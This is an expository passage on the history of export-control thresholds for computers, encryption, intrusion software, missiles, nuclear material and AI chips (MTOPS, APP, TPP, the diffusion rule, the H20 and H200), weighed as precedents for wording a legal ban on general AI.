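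Japan had a similar problem that spring with the PlayStation 2, which Sony had just released. In April newspapers reported that the trade ministry had placed the console under export controls because its image processing might help to guide missiles. Sony had to get permission to ship it abroad. The console went on sale in America and Europe that autumn, so the controls did little to keep it in Japan.

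Ten years later, in 2010, the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, linked 1,760 PlayStation 3s, together with graphics processors and ordinary servers, into a cluster called Condor. The Air Force gave its peak speed as 500 trillion operations per second and its cost as about $2 million. The project's main supply problem was a software update Sony issued in April 2010, which stopped consoles from running Linux, so the laboratory couldn't use updated ones as replacements. The manufacturer of a mass-market product could restrict its use more effectively than a customs officer could, at least for owners who installed the update.

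The Power Mac and PlayStation 2 show that a performance limit can cover harmless products if officials revise it too slowly. A government can fix that by raising the limit. Condor is stronger evidence against such limits because it shows that they can also miss machines they should cover, and raising the limit would make that worse.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Commerce Department rule that made the change, gives the reasons. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform quickly for sound and video. It therefore overstated those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably undervalued *vector*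 supercomputers, which apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers and do especially well on some military problems.

MTOPS had also become harder to calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), engineers sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential data, and even then experts had trouble agreeing on the right answer. In the 1990s the rating had been the most definable part of the system. Its definition no longer fitted well because computers had changed, not because anyone had made it vaguer.

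The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

*R* is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights are rough estimates of the share of peak speed each kind of processor achieves on real work.

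The guide uses AMD's Opteron, a common server processor of the time, as an example. It ran at 2.6 billion ticks a second and did two operations per tick, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. The Cray XT3 supercomputer connected hundreds or thousands of these processors through Cray's own network. A model with 1,024 of them rated about 1.6 WT, more than twice the new limit of 0.75 WT.

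If 1,024 of the same processors are spread across 256 ordinary servers, four to a server, and connected by Ethernet, the rating drops to 0.00624 WT, less than a hundredth of the limit. APP excludes processors joined by standard networks, so a cluster counts only as its fastest single server, however many servers it has. The exclusion even covers InfiniBand and Myrinet, which cluster builders used because they were faster than Ethernet. An SGI computer with 10,240 processors rated 0.98 WT, the same as a version with 512, because InfiniBand and Ethernet linked its twenty groups of 512 processors.

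Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a sensible measure for exporters because they can usually calculate it from published documents, without guessing what a customer will build. But it is a poor measure of what the customer can compute. A law on AI that used APP would treat a data centre full of chips on a standard network as a single server. It would also miss chips built for AI, which do most of their training work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

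A limit on total training compute avoids part of this problem, because the total is the same whether one machine does the work or ten thousand share it. An outsider would still have to find out which machines took part and for how long. The export rules, which left clusters out, offer no method for that.

The change also showed that the wording of the 1997 act was less rigid than it looked. The act used the old measure, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new one might need congressional approval. The administration instead sent Congress a report under the act's procedure for adjusting the threshold, and changed the unit without new legislation. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that this report, like its predecessors, didn't fully cover the three subjects the act required.

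### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

The new limit soon had to rise as well. It went to 1.5 WT in 2011, later to 3, then in steps to 29, and has stood at 70 since March 2023. Itrose 93-fold in about 17 years, doubling every two and a half years, while the old threshold had risen by nearly the same factor in six. APP has therefore lasted longer between revisions, partly because it leaves out clusters, which were the fastest-growing source of cheap computing power.

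Processors have still caught up with the threshold. AMD (2026) rates its EPYC 9965 server chip at 5.391 WT, seven times the 2006 limit for a whole supercomputer. Thirteen of these chips in one shared-memory machine would just pass 70 WT. A thousand servers with two of the chips each, connected by an ordinary network, would rate only about 10.8 WT.

Revision takes time because the Wassenaar members must agree before each government changes its own rules. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a reprint of the official announcement, shows that the members agreed on one increase in December 2009 but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011. The increase to 70 WT took fifteen months. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records a quicker revision, which the members agreed on in December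 2015 and the United States adopted the following September.

When a computer export threshold is revised late, the old limit is too strict, which mostly inconveniences exporters. A threshold for AI training might instead have to fall, because better methods could let developers build a prohibited system with less computing power. Any delay in lowering it would leave the limit too loose.

### The case for the moving limit

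Supporters of the controls could fairly reply that critics expected too much of them. A 2004 government review concluded that there was still a "controllable class" of expensive, specialized supercomputers with the most important military uses. Few companies made these machines, and buyers depended on the makers for support. A foreign laboratory that built a cluster instead got a machine that was worse at some problems and harder to run. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report the view that an imperfect measure was better than none, because everyone in the trade knew how to work with it.

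Delay can be valuable too. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, outsiders saw how poor its technology was, and McLoughlin and Fergusson treat this as evidence that CoCom's controls had worked. The planned economy was probably also much to blame, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. Keeping the later computer controls was at least fairly cheap. In fiscal 2004, licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to $35 million, while American exports of computers and components to China that year were worth $780 million.

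On this view, a limit that rises with the market is working as designed, because it is meant to cover only the fastest machines of the day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) describes such an increase. Servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching 29 WT and would probably pass it with the next generation of chips, and banks, hospitals and other businesses needed more of them. Wassenaar members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. The bureau expected the number of licence applications to stay the same.

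This is a good defence of a rule that protects a lead, and by that standard APP is reasonably stable. It is also definable, and an inspector who can identify the processors and the network can check the rating. But the bureau gave a commercial reason for the increase from 29 to 70 WT. It didn't identify any weapons work in that range that had become harmless, and legislators would need that kind of finding about superintelligence before they raised the threshold in a ban on it.

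## How dual-use control lists are worded, and which wordings lasted

The dual-use part of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers goods from gas masks to lasers in about 180 pages, six of them on computers. Many entries describe what an item does, what its makers designed it for, or who can buy it, rather than setting a speed limit that newer products would exceed. Drafters have had decades to find out which of these descriptions last. A law that banned general AI would probably need similar descriptions, at least for the narrow systems it exempted.

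### How an entry is built

The list has nine categories, such as electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers. Each category has five groups: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that test or make them, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology (know-how). The American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List*, has the same structure and adds items from separate agreements on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons.

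Entry 2A226 is a simple example of this method. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as covering valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or more, a bellows seal, and a body or lining of aluminium, nickel or certain alloys of them. Uranium enrichment plants need such valves because the gas inside corrodes most metals, but the entry doesn't mention uranium, and its criteria don't include the buyer's purpose. Anyone with a valve's specification can classify it, even before it is made.

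Most entries are harder to apply. Entry 5A002 covers encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main parts are these:

| Wording in 5A002 | Kind of wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed or modified to use" encryption | Design intent | Leaves out products that a buyer could adapt for encryption but whose makers didn't build them for it |
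| "Cryptography for data confidentiality" | Function | Covers keeping data secret; leaves out digital signatures, password checks and copy protection |
| A symmetric key "in excess of 56 bits" | Number | Leaves out weak encryption |
| Encryption that is usable, or that someone can switch on without a secure activation step | State of the product | Leaves out encryption that the maker has securely locked |
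| Security products, network equipment, computers, and other items that contain controlled encryption | Product type | Makes the entry reach almost any electronic device |
| Note 2 | Exclusion by application | Lets out smart cards, bank equipment and short-range cordless phones, among others |
| Note 3, the "Cryptography Note" | Exclusion by market | Lets out products that anyone can buy in a shop |

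A product falls under the entry only if the first five rows all describe it and neither note exempts it. The bureau gives the example of an exercise bike with a built-in web browser. The browser uses strong encryption, but it would be exempt as a separate product, so the bike is exempt too.

The number in the third row applies to older kinds of encryption. For newer kinds that should resist quantum computers, the list names the mathematical problems they rely on instead of giving a key length. An algorithm based on some other problem would fall outside that part of the entry until the members added that problem. Naming a technique has this weakness, and the drafters accepted it here, presumably because they had no usable number.

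### What the designer had in mind

American regulators used the phrase "specially designed" throughout their control list for years before settling on a common definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) proposed one, and the version that took effect in October 2013 has two steps, which exporters call "catch and release."

The catch covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry, and any part or software for use with a listed item. The bureau illustrates the first test with a garage door opener. An entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically, and an opener could send the signal. But the opener's range is short and its coding is simple, so none of its properties are peculiarly responsible for detonation. The catch would cover a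 transmitter with a longer range, stronger coding and signals specific to blasting caps.

The release applies only to parts, accessories and software. Suppose a company makes a pump for a listed aircraft. The definition covers the pump but releases it if a pump with the same function, performance, form and fit is already in production for an ordinary pickup truck. Screws and washers are released whatever they are used in. Complete products have no separate release, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain, so the "peculiarly responsible" test alone determines whether the definition covers them.

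A maker can also get a part released from control by showing that it developed the part for uncontrolled products as well as controlled ones, or for no particular product. It needs documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. Intent is therefore easier to verify than it sounds, because officials can check it against these records. But the company writes the records itself, and a company that expects an inspection can write a marketing plan that supports its claim.

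The more awkward problem for AI is that export control lists release general-purpose items, whereas a ban on general AI would have to control them and release specialized ones. The lists release a part developed as "a general purpose commodity or software", and the encryption entry exempts general-purpose computers and servers if their encryption meets certain conditions. Drafters define the specialized items and leave everything else uncontrolled, so they have never needed to define "general", and the lists offer little precedent for such a ban.

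The lists limit controls on know-how in a similar way. In the bureau's example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With manufacturing techniques A, B and C, a factory can make a product that runs at 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E count as "required" technology, so A, B and C stay uncontrolled even though the factory needs them too. A lawmaker could in principle treat AI methods the same way and control only the ones that turn a narrow system into a general one, but somebody would first have to identify those methods.

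### What the buyer will do with it

One rule covers dual-use items that are not on the list, and it depends mainly on their purpose. In 2003 Wassenaar members agreed to require permission for unlisted items sent to a country under an arms embargo if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be for military use. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints this agreement with warning signs for exporters, such as a customer who asks for a product that seems too capable for the job or who turns down routine installation.

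A rule based on military use can cover a lorry or a laptop, so the technical specification alone doesn't show whether it applies. Exporters can be certain that it does when a government notifies them. An exporter that already knows of a military use has to report it. The wording is also very stable, since it contains no technical description that could go out of date. Verification is difficult because officials have to learn of the sale and its purpose in time. A regulator could likewise notify an AI developer that its project needed approval, but only if the regulator knew about the project.

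### Changing the list by consensus

An Experts Group considers proposed changes to the Wassenaar list, and the Plenary, which normally meets each December, decides on them. The 42 member states make all decisions by consensus and keep the discussions confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page.

This works for routine maintenance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that in December 2025 the members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. Adding new technology has been harder. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia, which is a member, used its veto to block several additions.

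Some members of the various export-control agreements have gone ahead without unanimous agreement. The European Union's 2025 list included items that the members couldn't all accept, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The next EU update, in September 2026, adopted the decisions of 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes efforts to form a smaller coalition that might leave Russia out. Governments can act without unanimity because the shared lists, as SIPRI notes, bind them politically but not legally.

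One member can block the removal of an entry as easily as an addition. An entry may therefore survive for years because members can't agree on a replacement, and its age alone is weak evidence that it is any good.

Evans's doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), is the most thorough study of how members settle such disputes. Evans argues that the definition of a technology depends as much on the social relations around it as on its physical features. Members resolved disputes over quantum cryptography adequately, but had much more trouble with computers and with focal plane arrays, the grids of detectors inside thermal cameras. Quantum cryptography was then a specialist product with few buyers, while computers and thermal cameras had large or growing civilian markets in which every change in the wording cost somebody sales.

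### Encryption: a number that stayed and stopped mattering

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. An attacker who knows no better method has to try the possible keys one after another.

In the early 1990s the United States still classed encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which its intelligence agencies could presumably break. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's export browser in eight days on borrowed workstations. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke another in three and a half hours.

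By then the Clinton administration had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. It also allowed exports with 56-bit keys for two years, provided the company promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Trying every possible key would have taken nine days at the machine's speed of about 90 billion keys a second.

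The limit on encryption key length failed for a different reason from the supercomputer threshold. Key length was an excellent measure of what the government cared about, because a given length always allows the same number of possible keys. But trying those keys became less expensive. Within a few years, a student could break a key that the National Security Agency could break in 1992, so banks and shops couldn't rely on it. Moving from 56 bits to 128 added almost no burden for users, and foreign companies sold the stronger version freely.

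Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which used a *hash function*, a tool that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, to keep messages secret. The government controlled software that kept messages secret but exempted hash functions, so adding a short piece of code to an exempt tool produced a controlled one. In 1993 the State Department told Bernstein he needed an arms export licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995, a federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on that speech.

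The ruling never became settled law, because the court withdrew it that September to rehear the case and the government then changed the rules. The suit ended in 2003 after officials said they wouldn't enforce the remaining controls against Bernstein. A different appeals court had agreed in 2000 that code has First Amendment protection. An American ban on publishing the code of a forbidden AI model would probably face the same challenge. It is less clear whether the argument extends to a trained model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote or reads.

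The White House announced the new policy in September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers in most countries and sell retail products to foreign governments. Authors could put source code on the internet if they notified the government. Industry lobbying, bills in Congress and the Bernstein case all added pressure to loosen the controls, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

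The Wassenaar members had already adopted the 56-bit threshold in 1998, together with a 64-bit limit for mass-market products, and they dropped the 64-bit limit two years later. The mass-market exception now has four conditions:

1. Shops sell the product from stock to anyone, over the counter, by post, by phone or online.
2. The user can't easily change its encryption.
3. The user can install it without much help from the supplier.
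4. The maker will give the authorities technical details if they ask.

A further note requires that the product appeal to a wide range of people and businesses, and that they can learn its price without negotiating. Officials may also consider the quantity sold, the skill needed and the typical customers. Some American exporters must still file a classification request or a report when a mass-market product's key exceeds 64 bits, a requirement left over from the old limit.

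The 56-bit threshold is still in the American list in August 2026, although any ordinary phone exceeds it. The number is one of the most stable in export control, but it now separates very little by itself, because the exclusions determine the outcome of nearly every consumer case.

The mass-market note is easy to verify, since an inspector can check whether shops sell the product. The products it covers are harder to define in advance, because nobody knows before launch how widely a product will sell. The note also needs no revision, because a product leaves the controls when it reaches the market. This automatic release is sensible in a rule meant to spare ordinary trade, but in a ban on superintelligence it would have the same flaw as a threshold that rises with the market. Outside encryption, the list's General Software Note goes further and releases software that is on general sale or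 "in the public domain". If an AI ban included a similar note, a developer could escape the ban by publishing the model.

### Intrusion software: a description that caught the defenders

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry to cover such tools. To count as *intrusion software* under their definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that it runs instructions from outside.

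*United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, points out that the members controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. A separate line covered the technology for developing intrusion software, and that line caused much of the trouble.

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a web browser. To prove that it matters, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser run her instructions. That program fits the definition of intrusion software. Her notes on how it works are arguably technology for developing intrusion software, and if the browser's maker has engineers abroad, sending them the notes is an export. An attacker would do the same work but then use the flaw instead of reporting it.

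In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed an American version. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, according to the law firm Arent Fox's summary, *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the language was "overbroad, vague" and would harm the companies and researchers who defend computers, and that the bureau's published clarifications hadn't helped. Cisco, Google and Symantec also objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in late July (eWeek, *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*).

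The Wassenaar text was only partly to blame. EFF compared the American proposal with the British version, which used the same international entry but didn't affect vulnerability reporting, jailbreaking (removing a phone maker's restrictions) or *fuzzing* (feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks). EFF attributed the difference to the American draft's disregard for the list's general exemptions. Two competent governments reached different results from the same entry, which is close to a textbook failure of definability.

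The United States renegotiated the wording with the other members, and in 2017 they agreed on a narrower version. They replaced "operation" of, and "communication with", intrusion software with "command and control", which describes an attacker directing spyware on somebody else's machine and fits fewer ordinary tools. They excluded software that only provides updates the system's owner has authorized, unless the update installs an intrusion tool. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", but let national authorities check that an exporter qualifies.

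These exemptions bring purpose back into an entry that was meant to rely on technical description alone. They work because reporting a flaw is a recognizable activity, and an inspector can check whether the report went to someone who could fix it. An exemption for "defensive research" in general would have been much harder to check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a new American rule in October 2021 and put the final version into effect in May 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule's licence exception frees most legitimate trade in these tools but keeps tighter limits on certain countries and government buyers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department also blacklisted NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Naming the company avoided having to define the tools, but it only works against companies that officials have already identified.

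### The missile and nuclear numbers

Some numerical thresholds have lasted, including those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments set up in 1987 and which now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The founders chose 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as a strategic distance in a small theatre of war. Space rockets fall under the same rule as missiles, so officials don't have to judge what the buyer plans to launch.

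The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used *significant quantities* since the 1970s. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion.

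The usual explanation for their survival is that they are based on physics. A chain reaction needs a certain mass of plutonium, and competition between manufacturers won't change that, whereas computer speeds depended on what Intel planned to sell the next year.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's limits, a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, are less exact than they look. Engineers can trade payload for range, so officials have to estimate how far a missile could fly with a lighter warhead. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile that the United States believed belonged in the strictest category. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both limits. The 500 kg limit, set in 1987, was based on a crude early nuclear warhead design, and some later American warheads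 weigh less than 200 kg. The members responded in 1993 by adding a milder control on systems with the same range and any payload, but kept the original figures.

Drones are the best test of this wording because they changed the market without changing the physics of range and payload. The American Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 300 km, so it belongs in the strictest category. That category allows rare exceptions, and the United States had already approved Global Hawk surveillance drones for South Korea and Japan. As other countries began selling armed drones, the United States asked the regime to relax the rule but failed to get consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h as if they were in the milder category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review large drones much as it reviews crewed military aircraft. The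 300 km and 500 kg thresholds are still in the text, but the United States, which has the most influence over the regime, no longer applies them to drones it wants to sell.

The line also misses weapons that now matter. Iran's Shahed-136 drone can fly more than 1,000 km, but its warhead of about 50 kg is far below the payload limit. Russia has launched thousands of these drones at Ukrainian cities. Iran never joined the regime, so a lower payload limit wouldn't have stopped it.

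The nuclear quantities, by contrast, may have been too high from the start. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The US Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for one device, and in the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the IAEA should cut its figures several-fold. The agency usually defends the figures by saying that they include manufacturing losses and are meant for planning inspections. A significant quantity is only the size of diversion that inspectors must be able to detect, and holding a smaller undeclared amount, such as 7 kg of plutonium, is still illegal.

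A quantity of plutonium can be defined exactly, but whether anyone can verify it depends on the size of the plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant should separate about eight tonnes a year at full capacity. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there can't rely on weighing alone and also use cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

Physics explains why these numbers didn't need raising every year, but not why governments kept to them. Encryption had an equally firm basis in mathematics, yet governments relaxed controls on it within a decade. Governments seem to have kept to the limits on plutonium and heavy missiles because these have few buyers, nearly all of them governments, so hardly anyone loses money when a government refuses a sale. When a market for large drones appeared, the strictest missile rule weakened. The consensus requirement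 probably also helped preserve the printed figures, since no member could change them alone.

AI has a very large market, and nobody has found a threshold for it comparable to 8 kg of plutonium. The closest physical equivalents are the specialized chips used to train the largest models, and since 2022 the United States has tried to define which of them fall under export controls.

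## AI chip export rules since 2022

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips working together. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send the most advanced of these chips to China, which it normally refused to grant. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, the purpose was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons design, surveillance and military AI. More revisions followed, several because Nvidia had designed a chip to fit just under the latest limit.

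### Two limits in October 2022

Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing limit and a communication limit. The processing limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The rule counted communication speed because developers split a large model across many chips, which then need each other's results to continue, much like the linked computers that made the supercomputer threshold ineffective.

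Nvidia's A100, then its standard chip for AI training, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 scored 15,832 and exchanged data at 900. The rules covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure, and it lowered the communication speed. The A800, announced in November 2022, and the H800, which followed in March 2023, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but did the arithmetic for AI as fast as the originals. Chinese companies could legally buy both until the autumn of 2023.

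### Total processing performance and performance density

The revision of October 2023 removed the communication limit, as National Law Review reports, and kept the processing limit under a new name, *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula has a 2 in it because data sheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore get the same result by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

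The bureau also added a new measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only silicon made with modern transistors counts towards the die area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors.

The strictest controls now applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, a milder category just below covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

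The density threshold addressed a workaround, described by the law firm Baker McKenzie, in which a buyer replaces one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, so it would still need a licence. To avoid the licence requirement, the designer must either go below 1,600 or spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive. The MTOPS rules had no comparable safeguard against buyers who combined many small machines. Chips below 1,600 remain unrestricted, however many a buyer orders.

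Manufacturers' figures give these results:

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Die (mm²) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Free | Licence or advance notice |
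| RTX 4090D | 588.4 × 8 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | Free |

The limits of 4,800 and 5.92 are both slightly below the A100's figures, so officials seem to have based them on that chip, as their predecessors based limits on Intel's processors in 1999.

TPP does about as well on definability as MTOPS did in its best years. Two engineers with the same design would get the same number before anyone made the chip. The surrounding text was less clear. One commenter told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculation anyway. It also replaced a catch-all for any other item on the control list that met the same performance limits with nine specific entries. Commenters had warned that many exporters might find the catch-all impossible to apply.

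### Game cards and the data-centre wording

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games. It went on sale on 12 October 2022, five days after the first chip rule, and its TPP is higher than the A100's. Workstations took about two years to pass the 1991 supercomputer threshold, while this consumer product passed the 2022 performance threshold within a week. It stayed legal at first because its communication speed with other chips was below the rule's limit. After the bureau dropped that limit, it used the maker's intended purpose for a chip to spare gamers instead.

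A chip that isn't "designed or marketed" for data centres needs no licence under the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, the exporter can use a procedure called Notified Advanced Computing, in which it tells the bureau about the planned sale and waits 25 days for an objection. The same procedure covers data-centre chips in the milder category.

Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and in December 2023 introduced the RTX 4090D, which has 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of 4,707. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, has a TPP of about 4,750. The 4090D's performance density is 7.7, well over the 5.92 threshold, so a data-centre chip with the same figures would need a licence.

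Nvidia also sells data-centre cards that use the same silicon design as the RTX 4090, so an engineer can't tell from a die's circuits whether the rules treat it as a data-centre chip. Nvidia's description of the product matters more. Since 2017 the licence for its game-card software has forbidden most use in data centres, which supports the claim that the cards aren't meant for them but doesn't physically prevent that use. Workshops in China rebuilt RTX 4090s with slimmer coolers to fit them into servers. A statute that exempted AI "designed or marketed" for a single task would have the same weakness, because a developer could sell a general model as a tax adviser and customers could find its other uses themselves.

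The bureau later reversed the burden of proof for newly made chips. In 2024 investigators found that TSMC had made dies for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, that matched those in an AI processor from Huawei, a company under American sanctions. A rule of January 2025 required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer was on an approved list or a trusted party confirmed that it was small enough, for example by showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). This approach is a more promising template for an AI ban than the game-card wording. A law could presume that any model above a certain size is general and make the developer prove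 that it isn't, though it would also catch some harmless models.

### The H20 and the missing measurement

Nvidia designed three more chips for Chinese data centres to fit the new limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, below the limit of 2,400, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the limit of 1,600. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, so it needed a density below 3.2, and its density is 3.14.

The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's. But it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350, and it communicates with other chips at the full 900 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia had reduced in the H800. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new fragment of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. In late 2024 developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning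 before they answer, which made this kind of work much more important. The rule limited arithmetic speed, which mattered most for training, but did not limit memory speed.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence because of its memory and communication speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. By July the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. Around the same time, Beijing effectively halted the sales, according to TradingPedia (2026).

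### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration had tried to extend the system to the whole world. In its last week it issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Like the 1996 computer rules, it sorted countries into groups. It let eighteen close allies buy almost freely, refused sales to countries under American arms embargoes, and set quotas for most others. Small purchases were exempt, up to a limit that Faegre Drinker (2025) puts at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

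The rule also controlled unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. This was the American control list's first entry for AI models themselves, and the bureau never enforced it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't apply the rule and would write a replacement. The administration formally removed most of the text, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026.

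For those eighteen months a precise rule remained on the books, but the government had officially promised not to enforce it. The promise didn't cover everything. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the bureau had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that a company headquartered in China needed a licence for these chips even if it received them in another country. That requirement dated from 2023. Precise wording is of limited help if companies can't tell which provisions the government means to enforce.

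### The H200: a higher limit under another name

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips with case-by-case review. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, which gives it a TPP more than three times the licence threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the same government had blocked nine months earlier.

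The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Memory speed is now part of a published limit. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the 21,000 figure again seems to be based on an existing product's specifications.

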